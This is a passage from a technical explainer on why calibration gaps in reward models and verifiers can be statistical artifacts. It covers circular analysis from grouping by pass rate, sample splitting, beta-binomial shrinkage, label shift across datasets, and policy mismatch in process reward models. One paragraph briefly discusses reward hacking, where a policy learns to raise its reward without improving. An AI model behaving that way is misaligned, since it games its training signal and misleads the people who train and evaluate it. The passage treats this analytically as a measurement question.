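Suppose that true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a predictor gives every problem its exact pass rate as a score. A problem with pass rate p yields k correct solutions out of 8 with a probability proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(8−k). Averaging p with these weights gives the mean true pass rate of the problems with k correct:

E[p | k of 8] = ∫ p^(k+1) (1 − p)^(8−k) dp / ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(8−k) dp = (k + 1)/10.

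This is also the predictor's mean score in the group. The observed success rate is k/8, so the apparent gap is

(k + 1)/10 − k/8 = 0.1 − 0.025k.

The last column of the table gives the gap at the same observed rate when the analyst draws 64 samples per problem.

| Correct of 8 | Observed rate | Mean true pass rate | Apparent gap, 8 samples | Apparent gap, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.100 | +0.015 |
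| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | +0.050 | +0.008 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.7 | −0.050 | −0.008 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.100 | −0.015 |

No predictor could do better than this one, yet it looks overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. With n samples, the gap in the hardest and easiest groups is 1/(n + 2) in size, which is 0.33 for a single sample and about 0.0005 for the 2,048 samples that Snell and colleagues drew. The effect was therefore small in the early studies that defined difficulty by pass rate, but it matters in studies that copy their groups with eight samples, where the gap is 0.1.

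The size of the effect also depends on how widely the true pass rates vary. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.5, problems would fall into groups by chance alone, and a correct score of 0.5 would look overconfident by 0.5 on the few problems where all eight samples failed.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience and AI evaluation

Neuroscientists call the general form of this error circular analysis or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines double dipping as using the same data to select cases and then to analyse them. This distorts a result whenever the statistic would depend on the selection even with no real effect. One of the paper's examples of selection is dividing people into subgroups by their performance on a task, which is much like grouping problems by the policy's results.

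They demonstrated the error on brain scans of people who were judging pictures of objects. They used all the data to select the points in the brain whose activity differed between conditions, then split the data in half. They trained a program on one half to recognise from brain activity which judgement a person was making and what kind of object was in the picture. On the other half, the program was right more than 90% of the time for both, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they kept the test half out of the selection as well, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the judgement but only to about 75% for the kind of object, so the finding about the kind of object was real.

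Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this error in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They do not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result and the distortion may be small.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example closer to difficulty groups. Researchers sort neurons by their activity before an intervention and find that the quiet ones become more active afterwards and the active ones less active. The same pattern could appear in pure noise, because some neurons were quiet at the start only by chance.

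Zhang and Long show that such noise can look like a real improvement. They tested a rule that uses an agent's score without a skill to decide whether to load the skill. When they replayed the rule on the logged runs, it seemed to raise the pass rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. They then shuffled the labels that marked which runs had used a skill, which removed any real effect of skills, and the rule still seemed to add 4 to 7 points. The rule produced no statistically significant improvement on runs that were not used to fit it or make its decisions.

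Noise does not explain every pattern of this sort, however. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports item-by-item changes in accuracy for two families of language models. Items that started with low accuracy mostly improved and items that started with high accuracy mostly got worse, as you would expect from luck alone. But Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite, and luck in the starting accuracy would not produce that difference. An analyst who suspects circularity should therefore remove it and see what remains, rather than dismiss the whole result.

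### Splitting the samples

To remove the circularity, the analyst uses some of the samples to form the groups and the others to measure the gap. With eight scored solutions per problem, the procedure is:

1. Divide each problem's solutions at random into two halves, A and B, of four each.
2. Group the problems by the number of correct solutions in A, from 0 to 4.
3. In each group, calculate the mean score and the success rate from the solutions in B only, and subtract to get the signed gap.
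4. Swap the halves, grouping by B and measuring on A.
5. Average the two gaps for each group, weighting each by the number of solutions it rests on.

The proof that this works needs only one assumption, that the policy samples its solutions to a problem independently. The results in A then carry no information about luck in B. Whichever group a problem lands in, each of its solutions in B still succeeds with probability p, and their expected score is still m, the reward model's mean score over all solutions the policy might write to that problem. The expected gap in a group is therefore

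E[m − p | group].

If the score equals the pass rate, then m = p, so the expected gap is zero in every group. The false gaps of up to 0.10 in the table above disappear.

Splitting does not remove the effect of grouping by the pass rate itself. Write p̂ for the observed pass rate that defines the groups, based on n samples, and take a calibrated problem-level score r. Sampling noise in p̂ is unrelated to r, so the covariance of r with p̂ is the same as its covariance with p, which is Var(r) by the slope result. If the success rate in the gap comes from separate samples, its covariance with p̂ is Var(p). If it comes from the same samples, the success rate is p̂ itself, and the covariance is the larger quantity Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n. Subtracting gives the slope of the signed gap as the observed pass rate rises:

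same samples: −(E[Var(p | r)] + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / Var(p̂)

separate samples: −E[Var(p | r)] / Var(p̂).

Splitting the samples removes the term E[p(1 − p)]/n, which comes from sampling noise. It leaves E[Var(p | r)], the variation in pass rates among problems with the same score, so a calibrated score can still show the gaps described in the previous section.

The next table shows how much remains for three scores when pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 80/20 verifier from the previous section gives only scores of 0.8 and 0.2. All three scores are calibrated on this dataset.

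| Score | Gap at 0 of 8, same samples | Gap at 0 of 8, new samples | Gap at 0 of 4, split halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pass rate | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 80/20 verifier | +0.32 | +0.26 | +0.21 |
| Constant 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.33 |

Reusing the samples accounts for only 0.06 of the verifier's gap of 0.32. The gap of +0.26 that remains on new samples is still no evidence of miscalibration. The gap drops further, to +0.21, because four samples identify hard problems less reliably than eight. Problems with no success in four attempts have a mean pass rate of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for those with none in eight, so the two columns describe different sets of problems.

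If resources allow, an analyst should therefore use all eight samples for grouping, then draw and score new ones to measure the gap. A compromise that needs no new samples is to group on seven solutions and measure on the eighth, repeating this until each solution has been held out once. This is a form of cross-validation, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend, though they warn that the selection must be redone from scratch each time.

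The brain-scan example also shows that the split must come before any filtering. If all problems with eight failures or eight successes are dropped first, as is natural when assembling a training set, the choice of remaining problems already depends on both halves. Solutions that share a beginning, as in beam search, are not independent, so they belong in the same half.

Some comparisons don't require grouping by difficulty. Park and colleagues plotted a histogram of all the differences between the PRM scores and the success rates they had estimated for the same partial solutions. Noise in the estimated rates widens this histogram but does not shift its average, because the cases aren't sorted by estimated rate. Reusing samples therefore can't explain an overall tendency to overestimate, though it could still distort a breakdown of the same differences by estimated success rate.

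### Correcting the pass rates with a beta-binomial model

Splitting four samples leaves two in each half, which is very little to group on. For problem-level scores, the analyst can instead keep all the samples together and correct the observed success rates for luck. The usual model assumes that true pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and mean μ = a/(a + b). Given the pass rate, the number of correct solutions is binomial. After k correct solutions in n attempts, the expected pass rate is

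E[p | k] = (a + k)/(a + b + n) = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = n/(n + a + b).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each observed rate towards the dataset mean, more strongly when there are fewer samples. If pass rates are evenly spread, a = b = 1, which gives the (k + 1)/10 derived above.

The data themselves supply a and b. Observed pass rates vary more than true ones because of sampling noise, and removing the expected noise gives

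Var(p) = (n × Var(p̂) − μ(1 − μ))/(n − 1)

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/Var(p) − 1.

Suppose a fairly hard dataset has eight samples per problem, a mean pass rate of 0.3 and a variance of 0.0875 among the observed rates. Then Var(p) = (0.70 − 0.21)/7 = 0.07 and a + b = 0.21/0.07 − 1 = 2, so a = 0.6 and b = 1.4. Problems with no correct samples have an expected pass rate of 0.6/10 = 0.06, and those with eight correct have 8.6/10 = 0.86. Without the correction, a score equal to the true pass rate would look overconfident by 0.06 at the hard end and underconfident by 0.14 at the easy end. The error is larger at the easy end because high pass rates are rare in this dataset, so luck contributes more to getting all eight samples correct than to getting none correct.

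The corrected rate has to replace the observed success rate in the gap calculation. Using it only to sort problems changes nothing when all have the same number of samples, because shrinkage then leaves their order unchanged.

For response-level scores, the correction can create a new error. Suppose a perfect reward model gives 0 to each of eight wrong solutions. Their observed success rate is also 0, so the gap is correctly 0. Against the corrected rate of 0.06, the reward model would look underconfident, because it scored these particular solutions, while the corrected rate describes how often the policy would succeed on new ones. Splitting the samples avoids this mismatch because the scores and outcomes come from the same half.

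The correction also depends on the beta distribution fitting reasonably well. The fit may be poor if the dataset mixes ordinary problems with a block of practically impossible ones, like the 10 that Qwen3-8B never solved in 1,408 attempts. One check is to compare the fitted model's predicted number of problems at each value of k with the actual number.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also suggest simulation for data that an analyst cannot divide. For a reward model, the analyst replaces each outcome with a random draw that succeeds with probability equal to the score, regroups the problems by these simulated results, and calculates the gaps. Because the scores are correct by construction, any systematic gap comes from reusing the samples. However, the simulation assumes that a problem's average score is its true pass rate, so it leaves out the larger gaps that a calibrated but less informative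 score would show.

### Confidence intervals that resample problems

A dataset of 100 problems with eight solutions each has 800 outcomes, but outcomes for the same problem are related. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating repeated observations as independent. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise that a claim about a group of people should rest on the variation between people, however many measurements each person provides. Similarly, a claim about how a reward model performs on problems of a certain kind should rest on the variation between problems.

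With evenly spread pass rates, the true standard error of the overall success rate in this dataset is

√((Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/8) / 100) = √((0.0833 + 0.0208) / 100) = 0.032.

Treating the 800 solutions as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/800) = 0.018, which makes the 95% interval little more than half as wide as it should be. Increasing the samples per problem from eight to 64 lowers the true standard error only to 0.029, because it depends mostly on which 100 problems the dataset contains. These figures apply to the gap of a constant score. The error is smaller for a score that follows the pass rate closely, because the score and the success rate then rise and fall together.

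A bootstrap that resamples whole problems gives suitable intervals. The analyst randomly draws as many problems as the original dataset contains, with replacement, keeping each problem's solutions, scores and A/B split together. The analyst then regroups the problems, recalculates the gaps, and repeats the whole procedure a few thousand times. Each group's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its recalculated gaps.

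Bootstrap resampling does not correct for using the same solutions both to group problems by difficulty and to measure success. If eight solutions per problem serve both purposes, the group with eight failures has a success rate of exactly 0 in every bootstrap draw. The interval for that group's calibration error then reflects only variation in the scores, so it can be narrow and well above zero even when the scores equal the true pass rates.

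### Averaging the same samples as a training target

Some training methods also use a problem's average result over a few samples, but the average does not cause the same harm there. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a policy to state its confidence after each answer. Their method, DCPO, builds on a common training procedure that samples a group of answers to each problem. They sample eight and use the share that are correct as a target for the stated confidence. This share is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, with one eighth the variance of a single outcome.

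For a given problem, k/n averages to p over repeated groups of samples, so lucky and unlucky groups balance out during training. Difficulty grouping instead puts problems with the same k together, which sorts them partly by luck, so their average p generally differs from k/n.

Whether the noise balances out depends on the loss function. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) train a model to estimate its chance of success before it answers, using success rates over ten sampled answers as targets. They use cross-entropy, which is linear in the target, so noise in the success rates does not change which prediction is best on average. The noise does affect the evaluation, because they calculate the Brier score against the same kind of ten-answer rate. Even a perfect predictor would score about 0.017 if success rates were evenly spread. Their trained models scored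 between 0.078 and 0.141, so noise of this size would not account for most of their error.

DCPO instead penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, and the median of the targets minimises the average of that difference. Suppose the pass rate is 0.3 and the policy cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With single outcomes as targets, the median is 0, so the best confidence is also 0. Averaging over eight answers raises the median to 0.25, much closer to the pass rate. Averaging therefore helps more than it does with cross-entropy, but some bias remains. The proof that the best confidence equals the true success rate does not apply to DCPO, because it assumes a strictly proper scoring rule and absolute error is not one.

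Another of the paper's proofs uses the observed average in place of the true pass rate, the same substitution that creates the false gaps in difficulty groups. This leads to the conclusion that the group target reduces the variance of the training signal to zero. But the average changes with each new group of eight, so some variance remains. At a pass rate of 0.5, the variance falls from 1 to about 0.14 when the stated confidence is 0.8, but only to about 0.93 when the stated confidence is 0.45, which is close to the right value.

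The full method sets the target halfway between the group average and the individual answer's outcome. Its ECE across five mathematics benchmarks was 0.128, compared with 0.138 for single outcomes alone and 0.209 for group averages alone. Ma, Wen and colleagues explain that single outcomes let the model distinguish between answers more finely. That cannot be the whole reason for the difference in ECE, because a model can give every answer to a problem the same score and still be perfectly calibrated. The group-only version had a lower ECE than the full method on MATH-500 (0.038 against 0.049) but a much higher one on AIME 2025 (0.433 against 0.130). It was mostly overconfident on AIME 2025, so its scores probably did not reflect how hard those problems were for it.

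## How a dataset's difficulty mix reverses the sign of the gap

Sorting problems by pass rate can create calibration gaps for a reward model that is calibrated on the dataset as a whole. Switching to a dataset of harder or easier problems, however, can make the scores wrong across the entire new dataset, and this error shows up even when the analyst groups solutions by score. The same reward model can be overconfident on a hard dataset and underconfident on an easy one.

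### One verifier on three datasets

The 80/20 verifier gives 0.8 to 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. It is calibrated when half of the solutions are correct. If the base rate is μ′ instead, Bayes' rule gives the success rate of the solutions that score 0.8:

0.8μ′ / (0.8μ′ + 0.2(1 − μ′)).

| Base rate μ′ | Success rate at score 0.8 | Success rate at score 0.2 | Mean score | Signed gap |
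|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.356 | +0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.644 | −0.256 |

The overall gaps are the same as those for single problems with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but here the positive and negative gaps are real calibration errors. When every problem in the dataset has a pass rate of 0.1, a response scored 0.8 has a 31% chance of being correct, so the verifier is miscalibrated on that dataset by the ordinary definition.

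The reward model still distinguishes right from wrong solutions as well as before. Only the base rate built into its scores is out of date, and that is much easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a user only has to check a sample of solutions to estimate the new one.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. The share of correct solutions changes, while the scores of correct solutions keep their distribution and so do the scores of wrong ones. Suppose a score r is calibrated on data with base rate μ. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

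r / (1 − r) = [μ / (1 − μ)] × L,

where L is how often correct solutions get that score divided by how often wrong ones do. Under label shift L stays the same, so the new odds differ only in the factor in brackets. Writing logit(x) for the log odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), the corrected score r′ satisfies

logit(r′) = logit(r) + logit(μ′) − logit(μ).

For the 80/20 verifier, a score of 0.8 has log odds of 1.39. Lowering the base rate from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts 2.20, which leaves −0.81, or a probability of 0.31, as in the table.

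The correction moves every score's log odds by the same amount, so it never changes which solution scores highest.

The size of the uncorrected gap follows from the same assumption. Let d be the mean score of correct solutions minus the mean score of wrong ones. On the original data the overall gap is zero, which requires the wrong solutions to have a mean score of (1 − d)μ. On the new data the mean score is therefore (1 − d)μ + dμ′, and subtracting the new base rate gives

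gap = (1 − d) × (μ − μ′).

Because d is below 1 for any imperfect score, the gap is positive when the new dataset is harder than the one used for calibration and negative when it is easier. Scores that separate right from wrong less sharply have a smaller d and a larger gap.

Unlabelled scores are sometimes enough to estimate the new base rate, μ′. The 80/20 verifier gives 0.8 to a share 0.2 + 0.6μ′ of all solutions, so if 26% of them score 0.8, the new base rate must be 0.1. This works only if label shift holds, and it is hard to detect from the unlabelled scores when it doesn't.

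### A reward that erred in both directions

Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a reward on data with a known base rate, then used it on an easier and a harder set of problems. Their reward model, FxAI-DM, has 26.1 billion parameters and comes from FuturixAI, where both of them work. They asked it whether the final answer was correct, once with the two options in each order, and averaged the two probabilities because such models tend to favour an option because of its position.

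They then adjusted the log odds of this probability with two parameters, a multiplier of 1.036 and a shift of −0.556. They had fitted both on 1,024 answers to MATH problems from four other models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku), and 36% of those answers were correct. Because the multiplier is almost 1, the adjustment is close to a constant shift, which is the same form as the label-shift correction. They did not change the parameters after fitting them.

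In the main experiment, the policy (Qwen3-1.7B) trained on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 steps. Each step used 32 problems with eight answers each, for 25,600 answers in all. A program recorded whether each answer was correct, but its results did not affect training. Throughout the run, the mean reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the ECE was 0.074.

A second experiment used only the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts before training. The mean score of 0.28 and accuracy of 0.17 mentioned earlier come from this run, which had an ECE of 0.11. The reward was overconfident here, although the same frozen parameters had produced an underconfident reward in the first experiment.

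#### Whether label shift predicts both signs

The hard run's accuracy of 0.17 is below the calibration base rate of 0.36, so label shift predicts overconfidence. Correcting for this shift would add logit(0.17) − logit(0.36) = −1.01 to the log odds, turning a score of 0.5 into 0.27.

Agnihotri and Kapoor plot the full run's accuracy but don't state it as a number, so we have to estimate it from other figures. Before training, the policy solved none of its eight samples on 823 problems, one to three on 935 and at least four on the other 3,826, so its accuracy was between 0.36 and 0.75. During training, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all right or all wrong. If all-wrong groups were as common as before training, about 15%, then about 42% were all right, and accuracy was between roughly 0.57 and 0.72. Even an accuracy of 0.36 would make the run no harder than the calibration data,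 so label shift predicts underconfidence here, and both observed signs match the predictions.

The size of the gap is a harder test, because it needs the mean scores of correct and wrong answers separately. Agnihotri and Kapoor report an average reward of 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones in the hard run. But the reward in that run also included step credit, a bonus for the part of a solution before its first error:

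reward = score + (1 − score) × 0.5 × progress.

Progress is the expected fraction of steps that come before the first error. The averages of 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for incorrect ones can't be averages of the score itself. With 17% of answers correct, they give an overall mean of 0.46, well above the mean score of 0.28.

The step credit can be removed approximately. Mean progress on failed attempts was 0.51, so an average reward of 0.41 for wrong answers implies a mean score of about 0.21. For the overall mean to be 0.28, correct answers must then have had a mean score of about 0.62. If 36% of the answers had been correct, with these same averages, the mean score would have been

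0.64 × 0.21 + 0.36 × 0.62 = 0.36,

which equals the accuracy. On these rough numbers, the low base rate explains the whole overconfidence of +0.11 on hard problems. (Rounding in the published figures could move the 0.36 by about 0.02 in either direction. The calculation also ignores any link between progress and score among wrong answers.)

For the full run, with an accuracy between 0.57 and 0.72, the same averages predict a gap of about −0.13 to −0.21, at least twice the size of the observed −0.04 to −0.06. The scores must have separated right from wrong answers better in the full run. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.877 on the MATH answers used for calibration, 0.89 in the hard run and 0.956 in the full run. Label shift keeps AUROC constant, so assuming label shift looks reasonable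 for the hard run but is clearly wrong for the full run.

The ECE figures are consistent with this. In the hard run, the ECE equals the overall gap, so nearly every score bin was overconfident. In the full run, the ECE of 0.074 exceeds the gap, so some bins must have been overconfident while most were underconfident. Under pure label shift towards easier data, a calibrated score would be underconfident in every bin.

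#### What follows for their conclusions

Agnihotri and Kapoor say that the two parameters do not transfer to data in which 83% of answers are wrong, and that about a hundred labelled hard answers would fix this. The estimate above supports them, though the correction would be useful rather than precise. With only about 17 correct answers in the hundred, the standard error of the measured log odds is about 0.27, so a raw score of 0.5 would become anything from about 0.22 to 0.32.

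They also compare their reward with a judge built on the same underlying language model, whose verdict comes from the model's next-word probabilities. They fitted the judge's two parameters on the same 1,024 answers. In its own full run, the judge was underconfident by 0.09 to 0.13 and had an ECE of 0.141, about twice that of their reward. They take this as evidence that their reward keeps its calibration better. It probably does, but some of the difference may come from how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. If two scores are calibrated on data that is 36% correct and then applied to easier data, the one with the smaller d will show the larger gap, even if both were fitted equally well.

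The sign of the gap is not good evidence against reward hacking either, in which a policy learns to raise its reward without getting better. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the mean reward never exceeded the true accuracy, but we would expect that anyway with a calibration base rate of 0.36 and an easier training set. The gap also hardly moved in 100 steps, which is more reassuring.

The overconfidence may also matter less for training than they suggest. In the full run, their reward raised the policy's accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test set from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached with rewards from the answer key. In the hard run it reached 74.1%, against 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant. They blame this shortfall on overconfidence, which left correct answers with only slightly higher rewards than wrong ones. But the training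 method subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to each problem, so overestimating all eight rewards by the same amount has no effect.

Training depends on the margbetween the scores of correct and wrong answers, and correcting for a lower base rate can shrink that margin. For the 80/20 verifier, correcting the base rate from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the margin from 0.36 to 0.17. Recalibration would therefore make the scores on hard problems better calibrated, but not necessarily a better training signal. All of these training results come from a single run per reward with one small policy, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

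### Five domains and the exception for code

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the parameters fitted on MATH to 1,024 answers in each of four other domains. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are sets of academic questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MBPP+ consists of short programming tasks. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, adds the label-shift correction for each domain's accuracy to the MATH shift of −0.56 to give the total shift that the raw scores should need if only the base rate differed.

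| Domain | Accuracy | ECE, raw scores | ECE, MATH fit | Accuracy where raw score > 0.9 | Shift predicted from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.36 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.87 (128 answers) | −0.56 |
| GPQA | 0.39 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.76 (49) | −0.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.94 (224) | −0.06 |
| IFEval | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.91 (197) | +0.02 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.60 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.74 (487) | +0.42 |

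Lowering the raw scores with the MATH fit slightly reduced ECE on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, even though the raw scores there should already be about right and lowering them should make calibration worse. The result matched the prediction only on GPQA, whose base rate is close to that of MATH. So a base-rate correction that works between easy and hard mathematics can't be relied on between mathematics and other tasks.

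Code is the clearest case. Almost half of the code answers scored above 0.9, but only 74% of those were correct, even though code has the highest base rate of the five, which should make the raw scores too low. The MATH fit lowers a score of 0.9 only to 0.85, which is still at least 0.11 too high for these answers. Fitting the parameters on 100 labelled code answers instead reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

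The base rates suggest that the overconfidence on code has a different cause from the overconfidence on hard mathematics, though Agnihotri and Kapoor call them the same. The hard mathematics set has fewer correct answers than the calibration data, which by itself produces overconfidence. The code set has more correct answers, which by itself would produce underconfidence, so something else must be causing the error. Agnihotri and Kapoor's own explanation for code is a good candidate: a model that only reads a program can't detect an edge case that fails a hidden test. This limitation of the judge would remain after any correction for the base rate.

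### Testing the label-shift assumption

If a verifier separates correct from wrong solutions equally well on every problem, any change in the difficulty mix is exact label shift. This is because the score distribution of correct solutions and that of wrong solutions each stay the same across problems, and so across mixes.

At the other extreme, a predictor that gives each problem its exact pass rate needs no correction. Suppose half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. On a new dataset with only the hard ones, the predictor correctly scores everything 0.1. The label-shift correction from a base rate of 0.5 to 0.1 would wrongly lower the score to about 0.01, because it would count difficulty a second time. Real reward models are somewhere between the two extremes, since their input includes the problem as well as the solution.

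Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models as verifiers that reason about a solution and then accept or reject it. Each verifier judged solutions by all 15 models to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in two other domains. They divided the problems into four equal groups by the 15 models' average pass rate, then measured the share of correct solutions the verifiers accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected.

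If label shift held, the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected would not change with difficulty. In this test, acceptance of correct solutions rose steadily as problems became easier, across model families and domains, which violates the assumption. Rejection of wrong solutions showed no clear trend, which is consistent with it.

Their sampling makes the result more convincing. From 64 solutions per model and problem, they picked four correct and four wrong ones where possible. This fixes the base rate at 0.5 for most problems, so the rise in acceptance can't come from a larger share of correct solutions. It also means that their accuracy figures do not measure how often an accepted solution is correct in ordinary use, where the base rate is the policy's own success rate. On very hard problems, with fewer than four correct solutions out of 64, they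 used all the correct ones and filled the rest with wrong ones, so the base rate was below 0.5.

The verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own answers are more often wrong, so they reject correct solutions that don't match. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such an error.

The flat trend for wrong solutions is less certain because it is based on pooled solutions from all 15 models. On easy problems, most of the wrong solutions probably come from weak models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. This mix could hide a trend that would be visible for a single policy.

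#### The effect on the gap

As an invented example, suppose the 80/20 verifier gives 0.8 to only 60% of correct solutions on a hard dataset and to 95% on an easy one. It still gives 0.8 to 20% of wrong solutions on both.

| Dataset | Correct solutions scoring 0.8 | Success rate at 0.8 | Success rate at 0.2 | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (base rate 0.1) | 80% (label shift) | 0.31 | 0.03 | +0.256 |
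| Hard (base rate 0.1) | 60% | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.244 |
| Easy (base rate 0.9) | 80% (label shift) | 0.97 | 0.69 | −0.256 |
| Easy (base rate 0.9) | 95% | 0.98 | 0.36 | −0.175 |

Better recognition of correct solutions hardly changes the overall gap on the hard dataset, because few solutions there are correct. On the easy dataset, where most solutions are correct, it removes about a third of the underconfidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor's two runs show the same pattern. The label-shift prediction was close to the actual gap on hard problems but overestimated the underconfidence on the full set, probably because their reward, like the 15 verifiers, recognises correct answers better on easier problems.

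Adjusting for the base rate alone can also make scores too high. On the example's easy dataset, it would raise a score of 0.2 to 0.69, although only 36% of solutions scored 0.2 are correct. Labeling a sample and refitting would work better, particularly when moving to easier problems.

#### A change of policy

Wrong solutions can also score differently when a different policy writes them. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are much harder to detect. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong ones tend to reason consistently from an early mistake.

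A stronger policy therefore has two opposite effects. It solves more problems, which makes the old scores too low, but its remaining errors are more convincing, which makes the old scores too high. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both policies. If half of the weaker policy's solutions are correct, an accepted one is correct 75% of the time. If 80% of the stronger policy's solutions are correct, the label-shift correction, which adjusts only for the base rate, raises this to 92%. The true figure is 82%, because the verifier accepts a much larger share of the stronger policy's wrong solutions.

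### The rival explanation for process reward models

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes another reason why PRMs overestimate success. Developers often label training data by having a strong policy finish each partial solution many times. The PRM learns the strong policy's success rates, but people use it with a weaker policy that succeeds less often from the same point.

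They split the error on a partial solution c into two parts. Writing q₁(c) for the success probability of the policy that produced the training labels and q₂(c) for that of the policy in use, the error of a score r(c) is

r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)].

The left-hand bracket is the PRM's error for the policy it learned from, and the right-hand bracket is the difference between the two policies' success rates. If the strong policy successfully finishes a partial solution 80% of the time and the weak one 50%, a perfect PRM for the strong policy scores that partial solution 0.8. That score is overconfident by 0.3 for the weak policy, even though the left-hand bracket is zero.

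Qiao and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with images. They trained a PRM based on InternVL3-8B and first compared its scores with success rates from the same source as its training labels. The errors were spread around zero on held-out data from MathV360K, one of the training sets, but were substantially larger on Geometry3K, which was left out of training.

They then estimated success rates for a weaker policy, InternVL2.5-2B, from 16 continuations of each partial solution. The PRM now overestimated success on average on both UniGeo, which was one of its training sets, and MathVision, which was not. The bias on UniGeo is good evidence for the policy explanation, because its problems resemble the training data. The evidence would be stronger if they had measured both policies on the same partial solutions, since the comparison between MathV360K and UniGeo changes both the dataset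 and the policy. They attribute the larger bias on MathVision to unfamiliar problems, but a lower success rate there would have the same effect.

The two explanations make different predictions:

- No policy continues a finished solution, so the right-hand bracket is zero. A mismatch between policies in this sense can't explain the overconfidence of an outcome reward model such as Agnihotri and Kapoor's.
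- If a weaker policy is the whole cause, the overconfidence should disappear when the PRM is used with the policy that produced its labels, even on a hard dataset. If the difficulty mix is the cause, it should remain.
- A weaker policy rarely does better from the same starting point, so a mismatch of this kind should almost never produce underconfidence. A change of dataset produces it whenever the new problems are easy enough.

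Both causes can occur together, and on a hard dataset with a weak policy they shift the gap in the same direction. An analyst can separate them by having both policies continue the same partial solutions, which measures each bracket directly.

The last step of Qiao and colleagues' method gives more weight to the lower of several reward predictions for each partial solution, so it can only reduce a score or leave it unchanged. This suits a PRM known to overestimate, but it would worsen the underconfidence of one used on problems easier than its calibration data. A single shift in log odds would not always correct for a weaker policy either. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 on an easy problem is a change of −1.7 in log odds, while a fall from 0.30 to 0.02 on a hard one is a change of −3.0.

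### The same reversal in a model's stated confidence

The reversal also appears on named benchmarks when the score is a policy's written confidence in its own answers, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. These results don't measure a reward model's calibration, since no separate reward model is involved, but the arithmetic of the difficulty mix is the same.

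They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems from the DeepScaleR collection using RLCR, an existing method that rewards a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. The table shows the results on held-out DeepScaleR problems and four other benchmarks. The last column shows results for a version of the same model that had an extra training stage, described below.

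| Benchmark | Accuracy | Direction of error | ECE | ECE with extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | underconfident | 0.075 | 0.039 |
| DeepScaleR (held out) | 71% | not stated | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | overconfident | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| AIME 2026 | 48% | overconfident | 0.232 | 0.120 |
| NQOpen (general questions) | 23% | overconfident | 0.524 | 0.309 |

The model was fairly well calibrated on the mix of problems it had trained on, underconfident on an easier benchmark, MATH-500, and overconfident on harder ones such as MinervaMath. Accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 23.0 points on MinervaMath, which implies that it was about 6 points too low on MATH-500. A test on only one of these benchmarks would therefore suggest the wrong direction of error for the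 other.

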